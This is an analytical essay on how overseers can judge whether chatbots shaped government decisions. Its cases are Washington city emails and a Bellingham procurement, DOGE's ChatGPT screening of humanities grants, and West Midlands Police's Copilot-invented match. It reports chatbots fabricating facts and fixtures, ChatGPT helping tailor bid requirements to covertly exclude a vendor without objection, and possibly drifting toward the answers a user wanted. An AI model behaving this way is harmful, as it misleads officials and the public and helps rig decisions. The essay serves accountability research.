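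The overlap is nearly total, but the employee's prompt already contained the main point, that crews had been out. The city told Garcia that crews had made several trips to her street, but in the part of the prompt that Sanford quotes, the employee mentions crews and not her street. The employee may have supplied that detail elsewhere in the prompt or in the four added words. If not, ChatGPT made it up and the city sent it to a resident as fact. An overseer could settle this with the full prompt and the ploughing records.

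Garcia told Sanford that the reply made her wonder whether anybody had seriously thought about her complaint. Lund said the city allows staff to use AI as a "springboard" for such emails, and that they still apply critical thinking before they reply. Four added words are consistent with either account, because an employee who checks a draft carefully and finds nothing wrong leaves the same trace as one who doesn't check it.

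Lund's own letter supporting the Lummi Nation, a Native American tribe, shows more editing. The tribe had applied for a state grant to hire a coordinator for crime victims. Lund's assistant gave ChatGPT the state's call for proposals and asked for a letter with some facts about violence in Native communities. Sanford found that about half the sentences in the final version fully or partly matched ChatGPT's. This measure is looser than a word count because a sentence that shares one clause counts the same as one copied whole. Some of the shared phrases may also have come from the call for proposals, so an overseer would need to search both that document and the prompt for them.

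Someone had presumably decided to support the tribe before the assistant asked for the letter. The assistant let ChatGPT choose the facts, so the sentences stating them are the most likely to reflect ChatGPT's judgement. Lund said that she generally reads AI drafts from top to bottom and imagines that "a word or two" gets changed. The changes to this letter went well beyond that, which suggests that officials' recollections of how they edit are a poor substitute for the drafts.

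Everett Mayor Cassie Franklin sent a congressman a letter urging him to co-sponsor a bill that would make it easier for cities to buy police drones. Sanford reports that ChatGPT wrote all of it from a three-sentence prompt by a member of Franklin's administration. Franklin couldn't remember whether her staff had told her this, but said she was comfortable with their use of AI.

Three sentences leave little room for arguments, so ChatGPT probably supplied some of the letter's reasons for supporting the bill, and these may not have been Franklin's. If her police chief had already persuaded her, ChatGPT argued for a position she held for other reasons. If a staff member proposed the letter and she first read the arguments in the draft, ChatGPT could have influenced her without her ever using it. The employee's log can't show which of these happened.

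### Grant applications and policy drafts

An Everett employee used ChatGPT to help apply for $7 million in federal money for affordable housing. The employee uploaded city documents about the project and had ChatGPT answer some of the application's questions, including a section on racial equity. ChatGPT also wrote more than 20 letters of support for local leaders and organisations to sign, and an email asking them to sign. The final application included 23 letters, almost all identical to ChatGPT's versions.

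The match is strong evidence that these apparently separate letters came from one employee's chats, but much weaker evidence about whether the signers agreed with them. Applicants often draft letters for their supporters, and someone who signs another person's words may still agree with them. Franklin defended the practice, saying that grant applications are often similar and that AI frees staff for other important work.

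A Bellingham planner's chats about funding for cyclist and pedestrian safety come closer to showing reliance on ChatGPT's judgement. The application asked whether the project would benefit underrepresented communities. The planner gave ChatGPT this question and told it to write a response using project information from the city's website. The prompt doesn't show whether the planner already knew the answer and only wanted help wording it. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, objected to this use, arguing that grant applications include such questions to make people think about equity.

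Bellingham also used ChatGPT to draft its policy on AI. Over more than a year, an IT employee asked it many questions about AI policy, including the prompt "create an example ai policy for a city government". Seven of the ten guiding principles in the draft appear to be partly copied from ChatGPT's answers, with "AI system" changed to "solution" as the main edit. That prompt contained no principles, so the check used to clear the snowplough reply doesn't help here.

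The IT director, Don Burdick, said that staff had vetted the answers and that there was "a lot of back-and-forth". That may well be true. Bellingham might also have adopted much the same principles without ChatGPT, because government AI policies commonly emphasise security, accuracy and transparency, as Sanford notes. An overseer could compare the draft with older policies from other cities. A principle that appears in ChatGPT's answer and in Bellingham's draft, but in few earlier policies, would be better evidence of influence than one that every city has.

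The comparison should use policies written before chatbots were common. Cascade PBS's *Stories on city employees' AI use in WA leads to impact nationwide* says reporters in Chattanooga found that city staff there had also used AI to write their AI policy. If two cities' policies resemble each other because both came from ChatGPT, the resemblance doesn't show that the principles were standard. Stanford researchers plan to file hundreds of records requests and build a collection of government chat logs, which would make such overlap easier to find.

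Staff also disagree with ChatGPT in the Everett logs. One employee asked it for the main themes in public comments on the city's long-term development plan. Its answer described significant concern about the pace of development. The employee, who had looked over the 29 responses, replied that their tone was supportive of more housing and asked whether the analysis was correct. ChatGPT's reply contained a thank-you and a promise of a version that better represented the comments.

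If the city had then published the new version word for word, a text match would have shown 100% overlap, even though the employee made the central judgement. An overseer therefore has to read the whole conversation, because the last answer may contain a view that the official pressed on ChatGPT several messages earlier.

Staff also caught invented airport figures, a state law that doesn't exist, and errors in an analysis of housing costs by race. Everett's council later approved updates to the plan that included large paragraphs of ChatGPT's text, and Sanford found no apparent factual errors in the published version. The corrections are good evidence that these employees did not accept every answer. They are less useful for judging whether staff accepted ChatGPT's choices of emphasis, which can't be checked against records.

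### Influence with few matching words

An Everett employee asked ChatGPT for a speech that Franklin could give at a meeting of Sound Transit, the regional transport agency. Video of the meeting shows that Franklin's speech was only vaguely similar to ChatGPT's draft. She may have ignored the draft or restated its argument in her own words.

To distinguish these, an overseer would compare claims instead of words. She would list each proposal, reason and example in the answer, look for the same points in the speech, and set aside any that were already in the prompt or the mayor's earlier speeches. As with matching words, a shared unusual example is much better evidence that the speech drew on the answer than a shared general point about the value of public transport.

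Some prompts could affect a decision without leaving any matching text in official documents. One employee uploaded a draft tenant-protection law and asked what policy questions the city should consider. If ChatGPT listed eight questions and staff then discussed them, it would have helped set the agenda even if none of its words reached the final law. The effect of any question it omitted would be even harder to trace. Another employee asked for the best location for Everett's light-rail station, and ChatGPT suggested three. Franklin said she wouldn't trust a computer with such a decision. Sanford points out that it often isn't clear whether staff were relying on such advice or just testing what ChatGPT could do.

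### The Bellingham procurement log

Sanford found chats in the Bellingham records about a contract for the city's utility billing software. KNKX's *Bellingham staffer asked ChatGPT to ‘exclude’ vendor from city contract* (2026) describes how the employee in charge of the project used ChatGPT. In early 2025, staff from three departments attended demonstrations by five vendors and narrowed the choice to VertexOne and Origin SmartCity. After a second round in late February, the employee emailed a colleague that VertexOne was "by far everyone's strong preference" on technology.

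The law generally requires cities to invite competing bids. The employee drafted an email to the purchasing manager complaining that bidding would only mean "jumping through hoops", and asked ChatGPT to make the line more respectful. The manager decided the city had to follow its standard process. On 13 March the employee began drafting the invitation to bidders with ChatGPT, then moved on to the list of requirements each vendor would have to answer.

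The employee asked ChatGPT for requirements that would "favor VertexOne over Origin Smart City". It suggested five, and two of them appear verbatim in the final list. One called for a fully managed, cloud-based service, and the other for long-term support and at least ten years of financial viability. The employee later asked for a requirement that the product not be built on top of another company's platform, and told ChatGPT to tailor it to exclude Origin "without explicitly saying so". That text also appears verbatim in the final list.

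In these chats the employee steered ChatGPT. The employee had a favourite before the drafting began, and the late February email is a dated record of that earlier view. Kyle's release has no such record. An overseer should still check whether the employee had asked ChatGPT about the vendors before the demonstrations. Unless such a chat turns up, the log is much better evidence of what the employee wanted than of any effect ChatGPT had on that preference.

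Evidence of this kind is rare. Andrew Hamilton, a lawyer who specialises in procurement fraud, told KNKX that biased requirements are often too technical for outsiders to detect, and that cases usually come to light through a whistleblower. The City of Bellingham asked in its public notice for a "comprehensive, cloud-based" billing system that would work with its existing software. Many cities want cloud-based software, so a reader without the log would have no reason to object. Sanford says in NWPB's *Unpacked* (2026) that detecting the case probably wouldn't have been possible without public records.

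The city manager of Kingsland, Georgia, wrote a similar prompt. According to Raw Story's *'Reword this without sound like we broke the law'* (2026), which relays reporting by the publication Transformer, he wrote the prompt quoted in the headline after the city had passed a data-centre ordinance without a public hearing, and ChatGPT had written most of the ordinance. The prompt shows that he was worried about how his text would read. On its own, it doesn't establish that he thought the city had broken the law, since he may have thought the wording gave the wrong impression.

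Text matching alone would understate ChatGPT's role in the Bellingham contract. At least 16 of the 350 requirements match ChatGPT's text verbatim. That is less than 5%, but a single requirement can rule out a vendor, so an overseer needs to know which requirements match and how much each one affected the scores.

Checking against the prompt can also mislead. An overseer might credit the employee with the point about other companies' platforms because it was in the employee's prompt, but the employee may have got the idea from ChatGPT, which had mentioned in an earlier message that Origin used third-party software for part of its platform. The employee decided which company to favour, but ChatGPT supplied some of the reasons and never questioned the request. Some of its reasons were tentative. For example, it wrote only that Origin "may focus more on" connected devices and smart-city applications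 than on billing.

Thirteen companies bid. VertexOne won with 275 points to Origin's 190, although its proposal cost about $2.5 million over five years and Origin's cost $1.45 million. The employee sat on the selection committee, whose members each scored the bids out of 100. The employee's scores are unlikely to have decided the result, because VertexOne would have lost its lead without them only if the employee had scored it at least 85 points higher than Origin.

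But the other members used the same scoring sheet, which ChatGPT had helped write. Every member gave VertexOne full marks in every category except cost. They may have done so because the requirements suited VertexOne, because they already preferred it after the demonstrations, or because it was the better product. KNKX concluded that the effect of ChatGPT's text on the award was unclear.

After the broadcasters asked for comment in December 2025, the city brought in an independent investigator. Lund said an initial assessment had found context beyond what was in the messages. The records show no sign of a financial motive. The city had made no finding against the employee when KNKX published its report in January. It expected the inquiry to finish in early 2026 but does not appear to have published an outcome.

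An investigator could have the bids scored again without the requirements that ChatGPT wrote, either by the committee or, preferably, by people who had not seen the demonstrations. If VertexOne still won by a wide margin, those requirements probably did not decide the contest among the companies that applied. But other vendors may have read the requirements, decided they couldn't meet them and never bid. The investigator would have to find those vendors and ask them.

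## The humanities grant terminations, with chatbot answers set against outcomes

The Bellingham employee used ChatGPT on a single contract, so there was only one award to explain. In March 2025 a US official asked ChatGPT the same question about 1,162 grants, and within weeks the government had cancelled most of them. With that many grants, an overseer can compare the outcomes of those that got a "yes" with the outcomes of those that got a "no". A lawsuit also forced the government to hand over internal emails and its staff to testify, so outsiders know much more about the circumstances of these prompts than about Kyle's.

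The grants came from the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a federal agency that funds historical research, museums and archives. The official, Justin Fox, worked for the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which President Trump set up in January 2025 to cut federal spending. The Authors Guild, three scholarly associations and several individual grant holders sued. They won in the trial court in May 2026, and the government has appealed.

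### From staff ratings to termination letters

On his first day in office, Trump ordered agencies to end funding for diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), environmental justice and "gender ideology". NEH staff then reviewed the grants awarded since January 2021, according to the trial judge, Colleen McMahon, in *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026). They rated each grant "high", "medium", "low" or "N/A" (not applicable) for its connection to these subjects.

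Fox had meanwhile begun his own review by searching grant descriptions for words such as "tribal", "immigrants", "equality" and "gay". He sorted grants into "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants", labels he later admitted were subjective. On 12 March 2025 he and a DOGE colleague, Nate Cavanaugh, met the NEH's leaders. The same day Cavanaugh sent the acting chairman, Michael McDonald, a spreadsheet called "Biden Grants". It listed 1,295 grants with about $322 million left to pay, which Cavanaugh thought the government could "presumably" claw back. Fox and Cavanaugh received the staff ratings the next day.

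For each grant that staff had marked "N/A", Fox then gave ChatGPT the short description from the NEH's spreadsheet and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He told it to begin with "Yes" or "No" and explain in less than 120 characters. Neither he nor Cavanaugh read the grant applications.

One of the grants would have paid $349,000 to replace an ageing heating and air-conditioning system at the High Point Museum in North Carolina. *DOGE cancelled a $349,000 grant to replace a museum’s HVAC* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that ChatGPT answered "yes" on the grounds that the new equipment fitted the goal of "providing greater access to diverse audiences". ChatGPT also answered "yes" for a history of how the plastics industry got American cities to change their building codes. Its explanation restated the project's subject and added "#DEI".

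Fox merged these answers with the staff ratings into a list that gave each grant a "yes" or "no" for DEI and a "DEI Rationale". According to an annotated list of the court exhibits published by one of the plaintiffs, the American Council of Learned Societies (ACLS, 2026), Fox marked every grant that staff had flagged as involving DEI. DOGE's final lists had about 1,477 grants to cancel and about 40 to keep. Fox sent most of the termination letters on 2 April, under McDonald's name. DOGE terminated more than 1,400 grants worth over $100 million.

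### What only emails and testimony revealed

The prompts and answers survive in a spreadsheet that Fox compiled himself. Unlike an export from OpenAI, it contains only what he chose to copy, so it may omit answers he discarded.

ACLS quotes a last sentence of the prompt, missing from McMahon's quotation, in which Fox told ChatGPT not to use the phrases "this initiative" or "this description". People seldom ban a phrase before they have seen it, so Fox had probably tried earlier prompts and disliked how the answers sounded. Yet the answer about plastics begins "Yes. This description highlights". ChatGPT may have failed to follow the instruction, as it failed to keep both answers above within 120 characters, or Fox may have got that answer with an earlier version of the prompt. An overseer who finds a mismatch like this should ask for the original chats.

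The prompt does not define DEI. Fox said in a sworn pretrial deposition that he had given ChatGPT no definition and was unsure how it understood the term. His testimony rules out a definition supplied elsewhere, such as in an earlier message or in saved instructions.

Fox also testified in his deposition that he wanted the answers to help him "isolate" more grants to terminate. The prompt looks like a neutral request to sort grants, apart from the words "at all", which set a very low bar for a "yes". Rerunning the descriptions with a more neutral question could show how far his wording produced the "yes" answers, but it would not show his purpose.

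McMahon wrote that it would "hardly be surprising" if ChatGPT had inferred from Fox's repeated requests that he wanted reasons to call grants DEI, and had supplied them. Whether it could have done so depends on how he ran the prompts. If he put hundreds of descriptions into one chat, the earlier questions and answers would have been part of the context, and a string of "yes" answers might have made another more likely. If he opened a new chat for each grant, ChatGPT would have had no such pattern to follow unless its memory feature carried something over. ChatGPT did not always answer "yes". Rogelberg found 11 grants for heating and air-conditioning equipment in the spreadsheet, and ChatGPT flagged only two.

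McDonald testified that he did not know Fox had used ChatGPT, and that he did not consider AI a suitable tool for choosing grants to terminate. Even a complete log of Fox's chats could not have established either point. When lawyers showed McDonald some of the rationales, he agreed that the rationales did not identify any DEI in the projects.

It took both emails and testimony to identify who made the decisions. The termination letters carried McDonald's name, and he testified that he "was the final decider". But on 1 April 2025 he had written to Fox that it was "your decision on whether to discontinue funding any of the projects". Fox sent the letters from an address outside the NEH, and McDonald testified that he had not typed the signature. Cavanaugh testified that he and Fox had rejected McDonald's recommendation to spare some grants. McMahon concluded that DOGE had made the decisions.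 The evidence for this is strong, particularly McDonald's email, which he wrote a month before anyone sued and which contradicts the government's later position in court.

Emails written at the time can mislead too. On 31 March Fox told McDonald that "we're getting pressure from the top". Cavanaugh later testified that no such pressure had come from the White House and that the message was a tactic to speed things up. An overseer who had the emails but not the testimony might have concluded that the White House was setting the timetable.

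### Comparing the answers with the outcomes

ChatGPT gave an answer for each of the 1,162 grants, and DOGE then terminated or kept each grant. If the answers determined DOGE's decisions, it should have terminated the "yes" grants and kept the "no" grants. If it terminated about the same share of both groups, the answers probably made little difference.

The reported totals fill in part of this table, but they need checking first. ACLS counts 1,162 descriptions and Rogelberg counts 1,163. McMahon cites rows 2 to 1163 of the spreadsheet, which is 1,162 rows, so Rogelberg's figure may include the header row.

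The number of "yes" answers is less certain. Rogelberg reports that ChatGPT flagged 1,057 grants. McMahon gives the same number for grants that DOGE identified as DEI "in this manner" and then terminated. She cites the list of terminated grants, not the spreadsheet of answers. Both can be right if DOGE terminated every grant that got a "yes", which is plausible because Cavanaugh testified that a grant related to DEI could not go on the "keep" list.

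If so, ChatGPT answered "no" for the other 105 grants. Rogelberg reports that DOGE kept 42 grants, close to McMahon's figure of about 40. Even if all 42 came from the 105, DOGE terminated the remaining 63.

| ChatGPT's answer | Terminated | Kept | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 1,057 | 0 | 1,057 |
| No | At least 63 | At most 42 | 105 |
| Total | At least 1,120 | At most 42 | 1,162 |

On these figures DOGE terminated at least 60% of the grants that ChatGPT had cleared, so a "no" gave a grant little protection.

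The table is provisional. If the 1,057 includes grants that staff had flagged, ChatGPT gave fewer "yes" answers and more "no" answers than the table shows. DOGE would then have terminated even more of the "no" grants, since it kept only about 40 grants. The table also assumes that DOGE either terminated or kept every grant, although a few may already have ended. An overseer could get exact numbers by matching the spreadsheet of answers to the final lists, grant by grant. These files are all court exhibits.

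McDonald's email of 1 April is separate evidence that DOGE planned to terminate "no" grants. He asked Fox to spare projects wherever the rationale "makes clear that there is no DEI component", which implies that some such projects were on the list to cancel. He later explained that he had been concerned about rationales too weak to justify the label, so he may have had some "yes" grants in mind. But he also wrote, in a passage Rogelberg quotes, that many of the projects were "harmless when it comes to promoting DEI".

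The table also gives a rough upper limit on how many terminations the answers could have caused. If ChatGPT had answered "no" for all 1,057 grants it flagged, and DOGE had treated them like the grants that did get a "no", DOGE would still have terminated at least 60% of them, or about 634, and kept at most 423.

The true number is probably far below 423, because the two groups of grants already differed. The "keep" list consisted largely of archival projects, such as the papers of George Washington and Thomas Jefferson. Fox and Cavanaugh might have spared those regardless of ChatGPT's answers, and they had less reason to spare a history of plastics.

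A fairer comparison would use similar grants that got different answers, starting with the 11 for heating and air conditioning. ChatGPT flagged the High Point Museum and a museum in Vermont, whose description mentioned climate change, but not the other nine. Rogelberg does not report what happened to those nine. If DOGE terminated all nine, the "yes" almost certainly made no difference to High Point. If it kept eight of them, the "yes" is probably why the museum lost its grant. The emphasis on archives in the "keep" list makes it more likely that DOGE terminated all nine.

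### Whether ChatGPT selected the grants or supplied reasons for cutting them

Officials may use a chatbot to help them choose, or to justify a choice they have already made. Fox got his answers before the termination letters went out, so he was not using them to justify terminations already carried out. But he may have got them after he and Cavanaugh had decided to cancel nearly everything.

There is good evidence that DOGE's aims went well beyond DEI. Cavanaugh sent the "Biden Grants" spreadsheet before Fox had the staff ratings he used to pick grants for ChatGPT. McDonald testified that the objective was to "start afresh" with "a clean slate". Adam Wolfson, a senior NEH official, recalled Fox and Cavanaugh making clear that they also wanted to remove grants that didn't fit the new administration's priorities. In an email of 1 April, McDonald mentioned a further aim, reducing the deficit.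 Someone with these aims may have needed no reason to terminate a grant except that the Biden administration had awarded it and money remained to be paid. ChatGPT would then have done little more than fill in the "DEI Rationale" column.

The "Biden Grants" spreadsheet is the closest thing to a dated record of what Fox and Cavanaugh wanted before they had ChatGPT's answers. It is weaker evidence than the Bellingham employee's email, which named a preferred vendor, because a list of grants with money left may be only a list of candidates for termination. McDonald said the presumption was that such grants "needed to be reviewed".

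If the rationales were mainly for show, they were for someone other than the grant holders, who apparently did not see them. One version of the termination letter told grant holders that the NEH was redirecting its money "in furtherance of the President's agenda" and did not mention DEI. McDonald received the rationales, but they can hardly have persuaded him, since he objected to some of them and DOGE overruled him. DOGE did use the DEI label in public, posting on X in May 2025 that future grants would go to "non-DEI, pro-America causes".

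The best evidence that ChatGPT selected grants is that staff had marked these ones "N/A", meaning the NEH's review had given DOGE no reason to cancel them under the orders on DEI. Fox testified that he was looking for additional grants to put "on the road to termination", and ChatGPT gave him a way to find them among more than a thousand descriptions. His keyword search probably would not have caught a grant for an air-conditioning system. Fox called the answers an "intermediary step", but according to McMahon, neither Fox nor the government identified any case in which he reviewed a "yes", disagreed with it and kept the grant.

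Both accounts could be true. Fox may have put the "yes" grants on the list because of ChatGPT's answers, and DOGE may then have decided to terminate most of the "no" grants as well. In that case, ChatGPT's "yes" put the plastics project on the list, but DOGE would have cancelled it a little later anyway. The answer would have changed only the stated reason for the termination and perhaps when Fox added the project to the list.

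Earlier versions of the list would help to test this. McMahon found that, shortly before the terminations, DOGE added more grants that staff had marked "N/A", including one to Seton Hall University for educational programmes about the Holocaust. If ChatGPT had answered "no" for those grants, that answer had kept them off the list until the last few days. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case summary, *Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, mentions a shared spreadsheet that several agencies could edit. If its version history survives, an overseer could see when each grant was added to the list and whether the "yes" grants came first.

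Many of ChatGPT's answers were strange. It flagged, for example, the restoration of a Dutch colonial house in Albany and the digitisation of old Boston Pops concerts. This is strong evidence that nobody checked the explanations carefully, but it doesn't show which account is right. Fox could have skipped checking them because he trusted every "yes", or because he meant to cancel the grants regardless.

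His later agreement with ChatGPT is also weak evidence. In his deposition he defended ChatGPT's "yes" for a documentary about Jewish women's slave labour during the Holocaust, calling the project "inherently related to DEI". But he said this in January 2026, long after he had seen the answer and DOGE had cancelled the grant, so it can't show how he would have classified the project if he had read the description before seeing ChatGPT's answer.

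Fox's keyword lists are more useful because he had made them by the first meeting with the NEH. A virtual-reality project about Indigenous culture at Mesa Verde National Park was already among his "Craziest Grants", so ChatGPT is unlikely to have changed the outcome. An overseer should set aside the grants on those lists, along with any that staff had flagged. ChatGPT's answers are most likely to have mattered for the remaining grants, which only ChatGPT had linked to DEI.

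On the available evidence, ChatGPT supplied DOGE's recorded reasons for cancelling about a thousand grants but probably changed the outcome for far fewer. The matched lists could still overturn this conclusion, for example if DOGE kept most of the "no" grants that closely resembled "yes" grants.

### How the court obtained the records

The government first gave the court 27 documents, according to McMahon (the Clearinghouse summary gives 23). All came from the NEH, and none showed how the grants had been chosen or that anyone had used keyword searches or AI.

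When a US court reviews an agency's decision, it is supposed to see everything the decision-makers considered, directly or indirectly. But the agency assembles this record, so the risk of selective disclosure is much the same as when DSIT sorted Kyle's chats. In court, however, a judge can order a wider search and question the people involved.

McMahon did so in December 2025. She could tell that the record was incomplete without knowing what was missing. The government had produced a few dozen documents to explain some 1,400 terminations. Email attachments and the shared spreadsheet were absent. The acting chairman's sworn statements showed that DOGE had helped to choose the grants, yet the record contained nothing from DOGE. Any overseer can make similar checks by listing the files and people that the released documents mention and asking for whatever is missing.

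In January 2026 the government produced about 3,700 more documents. These documents and the depositions first revealed to the court that Fox had used ChatGPT. The government withheld another 96 documents, claiming legal privilege, and McMahon ordered it to hand them over. She later wrote that the government had not made a good-faith search and that the court had received false assurances that the first record was complete.

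The new evidence helped the plaintiffs. In July 2025, before she saw it, McMahon found that they were likely to succeed on their free-speech claim, but not on their claim that DOGE had exceeded its legal powers. In May 2026 she ruled for them on both. The emails and testimony about who made the decisions probably mattered more to the claim about DOGE's powers than the ChatGPT answers did, since DOGE could have taken over the process without AI.

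Compelled disclosure is slow and can only recover records that still exist. The ChatGPT records came out nine months after the terminations, and only because grant holders and their associations went to court. If Fox had deleted his spreadsheet and his chats, the rationales in the merged list might have been the only remaining evidence, and McDonald recalled nothing that would have connected them to ChatGPT.

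### Why the government was responsible for ChatGPT's answers

The government argued that if anyone had classified grants by viewpoint, it was ChatGPT. McMahon rejected this because DOGE had chosen the tool, written the prompt, picked DEI as the test and adopted the answers. She called ChatGPT "the Government's chosen instrument" and compared its use to lawyers filing briefs that cite cases a chatbot invented. Courts have sanctioned such lawyers even though they did not make up the cases.

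Under this reasoning, the government is responsible whether or not ChatGPT changed the outcome, so there is no need to estimate how many grants would have survived without it. Suppose Fox would have cancelled the plastics project as DEI in any case, and ChatGPT only wrote the explanation. The government then cancelled the grant because of a viewpoint it believed the project expressed. Now suppose Fox had no objection to the project until ChatGPT answered "yes". The government still cancelled the grant for a perceived viewpoint, because Fox adopted the answer.

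In McMahon's view, DOGE committed the violation by trying to eliminate grants that it perceived as expressing disfavoured ideas, whether or not they did, so it also didn't matter that many of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, the court found that terminating grants over their perceived connection to the Biden administration also violated the First Amendment, so the government could not have defended the terminations by showing that it wanted to cancel everything from the Biden years. McMahon's finding that DOGE had no authority over the grants would apply even if every ChatGPT answer had been accurate.

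McMahon wrote that DOGE terminated the 1,057 grants because of their link to DEI "and that basis alone". This is well supported as a description of the label DOGE applied, but as a claim about cause it is difficult to reconcile with evidence elsewhere in her opinion that officials wanted a clean slate and that DOGE's aims extended beyond DEI. The ruling does not prove that ChatGPT determined what happened to the grants. McMahon decided the case without a trial because she found no genuine dispute about the facts that mattered to the legal claims, and ChatGPT's effect on the number of terminations was not one of those facts.

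She ordered the government to withdraw the termination letters. The Spokesman-Review's *Judge rules DOGE’s cuts to humanities grants were unconstitutional* reports that the order does not require the government to pay the grants immediately. The government appealed to the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, on 6 July 2026, and the appeal was still pending in late August. According to ACLS (2026), the plaintiffs' separate appeal before the same court concerns the closure of NEH offices and programmes.

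In the trial court, the government argued that the case was a contract dispute and belonged in the Court of Federal Claims, which hears claims for money against the United States. If the appeals court accepts that argument, it could overturn the judgment without rejecting any of the evidence about how Fox used ChatGPT.

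## West Midlands Police, Copilot and the order of events

On 6 November 2025 the English football club Aston Villa played the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv in Birmingham. The local authorities had barred Maccabi's supporters. A West Midlands Police report on the risks mentioned an earlier match between Maccabi and the London club West Ham United. Microsoft Copilot had invented that match, and the police had not checked it. Computing's *West Midlands police admit AI error* described this in its headline as the error "behind" the ban.

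To test that description, an overseer has to find out whether the police had Copilot's answer before they decided what to recommend. The court in the humanities case had the prompt and the answers, but nobody has published the police's prompt or Copilot's answer, so the overseer has to rely mostly on dates.

### The dated sequence

According to the home secretary's statement in Hansard's *Wednesday 14th January 2026* (2026), Birmingham City Council made the decision on the advice of its safety advisory group, which acted on a police recommendation. These groups bring together the council, the police, the club and others to discuss the safety of an event. Within the police, a "gold" commander set the strategy for the match and a "silver" commander planned how to carry it out.

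The fullest chronology is in a letter of 14 January 2026 by Sir Andy Cooke, then the chief inspector of constabulary. Cooke (2026), in *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups*, drew on about 200 documents, 20 interviews, and recordings of meetings held by the police and the advisory group. He did not date the Copilot search. The force's chief constable, Craig Guildford, told MPs in a letter on 15 January that an intelligence manager had used Copilot on 5 September while researching when Maccabi had last played in the UK (Guildford, 2026).

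| Date in 2025 | Event | Where the false fixture appeared |
|---|---|---|
| 5 September | The intelligence manager uses Copilot | In an email to the silver commander, who noted it in his plan |
| 17 September | The police hold their first gold meeting | In the intelligence manager's briefing |
| 1 October | An officer holds a video call with Dutch police | No report of it in the call |
| 7 October | The police brief the advisory group orally | No report of it in the briefing |
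| 10 October | The gold commander writes to the group's chair | No report of it in the letter |
| 16 October | The group advises that Maccabi should get no tickets | Not in the police's oral briefing |
| 24 October | The group meets to reconsider | In the police's written report |

The commanders therefore had the false fixture before anyone recommended a ban. Guildford had already given MPs two wrong accounts of where the fixture came from, so his date needs checking, which the timestamp on the 5 September email should make possible.

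Other parts of the sequence are less certain. The officer who spoke to the Dutch police took handwritten notes, typed them into an email on 9 October and threw the originals away. By then his force had told the advisory group that it would prefer no away supporters. On the same day, according to the Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), the group's chair asked the force for a "slightly more clear rationale". Knowing what his force had recommended and that it needed reasons may have affected which parts of the call the officer typed up.

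Summaries of meetings can also mislead. In the Home Affairs Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026), MPs read the minutes of 7 October as showing that the police had proposed a ban "in the absence of intelligence". Guildford's letter quotes more of the passage, in which the phrase concerns Aston Villa's own supporters. The council recorded the meeting, so an overseer could listen to the recording instead of relying on either reading.

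### What the false fixture could have changed

The written report reached the advisory group eight days after the group had advised against selling tickets to Maccabi's supporters, so it can't have caused that advice. In August 2026, the Independent Office for Police Conduct (IOPC) wrote that the briefing of 24 October "underpinned the decision to ban Maccabi fans", but the briefing could only have supported a decision to keep the ban.

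The report may have influenced the decision to keep the ban. The chair said the group would treat it as the basis for "a wholly fresh consideration of the issue", and the ban stayed. But the police wrote the report after heavy public criticism, when they had a recommendation to defend, so it is better evidence of how they justified the ban in late October than of why they had proposed it weeks earlier.

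The false fixture could have affected the group's original advice only indirectly, through the police commanders who recommended the ban. Cooke thought the errors in the written report "would of course have been" in the commanders' minds when they chose their recommendation. Guildford's dates support this for the West Ham match, but not for every error. The written report gave the number of Dutch officers on duty in Amsterdam, where Maccabi had played Ajax in November 2024, as 5,000, but the gold commander's letter of 10 October had given it as 2,000. The higher figure may have entered the police's account only after the group had given its advice.

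Even for the West Ham match, exposure and uptake are much easier to show than influence. The commanders knew of the supposed match for nearly four weeks while they were still planning to admit away supporters. According to Cooke, they changed their position after the call with the Dutch police and a review of official Dutch reports. The sentence he quotes about West Ham gives a competition and a date but mentions no disorder. If anything, a recent trouble-free visit to London would have been a reason to let the supporters in.

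The commanders also do not seem to have treated the West Ham match as important. Cooke found that they consulted only the Dutch police about Maccabi's supporters. If they had cared what happened at West Ham, they would presumably have called the police in London, who would have told them that there had been no such match. West Midlands Police would very probably have made the same recommendation if the match had never been mentioned.

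### The claims about Amsterdam

Copilot may have mattered more through claims about Amsterdam that attracted less attention. There was serious disorder around the Ajax match, and Guildford agreed with MPs that what the Dutch police said about it on 1 October was the "tipping point" for the ban. The Home Affairs Committee later saw confidential evidence that some of the force's key claims about Amsterdam had also come from a Copilot query.

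Some of this material was in the letter of 10 October, so it reached the group's chair six days before the group gave its advice. The committee lists three questionable claims from the letter, about the number of Dutch police, people thrown into a river, and disorder "targeted towards Muslim communities". It does not identify which of them came from Copilot. The number of Dutch police may not have, because police records attribute the figure of 2,000 to the Dutch commanders.

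The committee gives no date for the Amsterdam query, and the search that Guildford dated to 5 September was about Maccabi's last match in the UK. If the Amsterdam query dates from September, the answer could have helped persuade the commanders to recommend a ban. If it dates from 9 or 10 October, after the chair had asked for a clearer rationale, Copilot supplied arguments for a preference the police had already stated. The second possibility resembles the account of the humanities grants in which ChatGPT only filled in a column of reasons.

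The briefing of 7 October slightly favours the later date. Cooke found it materially accurate apart from one discrepancy about burning flags, which a different police representative introduced. The exaggerated claims appeared three days later. But the police also left those claims out of their briefing on 16 October, when they certainly had them, so their absence on 7 October is weak evidence that nobody had yet asked Copilot.

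On 2 October, the day after the Dutch call, a terrorist attacked a synagogue in Manchester, which Cooke says heightened the significance of the match. The police had also received intelligence in September that some people in Birmingham were calling on others to "arm themselves" before the match. Timing alone can't separate the effect of the call from that of the attack, and the officers gave their own explanations months later, when they were under scrutiny.

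### How the use of Copilot came to light

When MPs asked Guildford about the West Ham match on 1 December 2025, he denied that it came from an AI search and blamed "social media scraping". On 6 January he told them the force did not use AI. According to Computing, he said an officer had searched football intelligence systems, found nothing and "basically Googled" it. The force also told The JC, a Jewish newspaper, that the result came from "a simple internet search" without AI.

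Someone else in the force told Cooke's inspectors that the match came from Copilot and called it "an AI hallucination", meaning a falsehood that a model presents as fact. Guildford wrote that he learned of the Copilot search on Friday 9 January. He corrected his evidence in a letter to the committee dated 12 January and retired that week. The committee concluded that he had not intentionally misled it. But it understood that someone had disclosed the use of AI within the force by 6 January, and criticised his "remarkable lack of professional curiosity" in not finding out.

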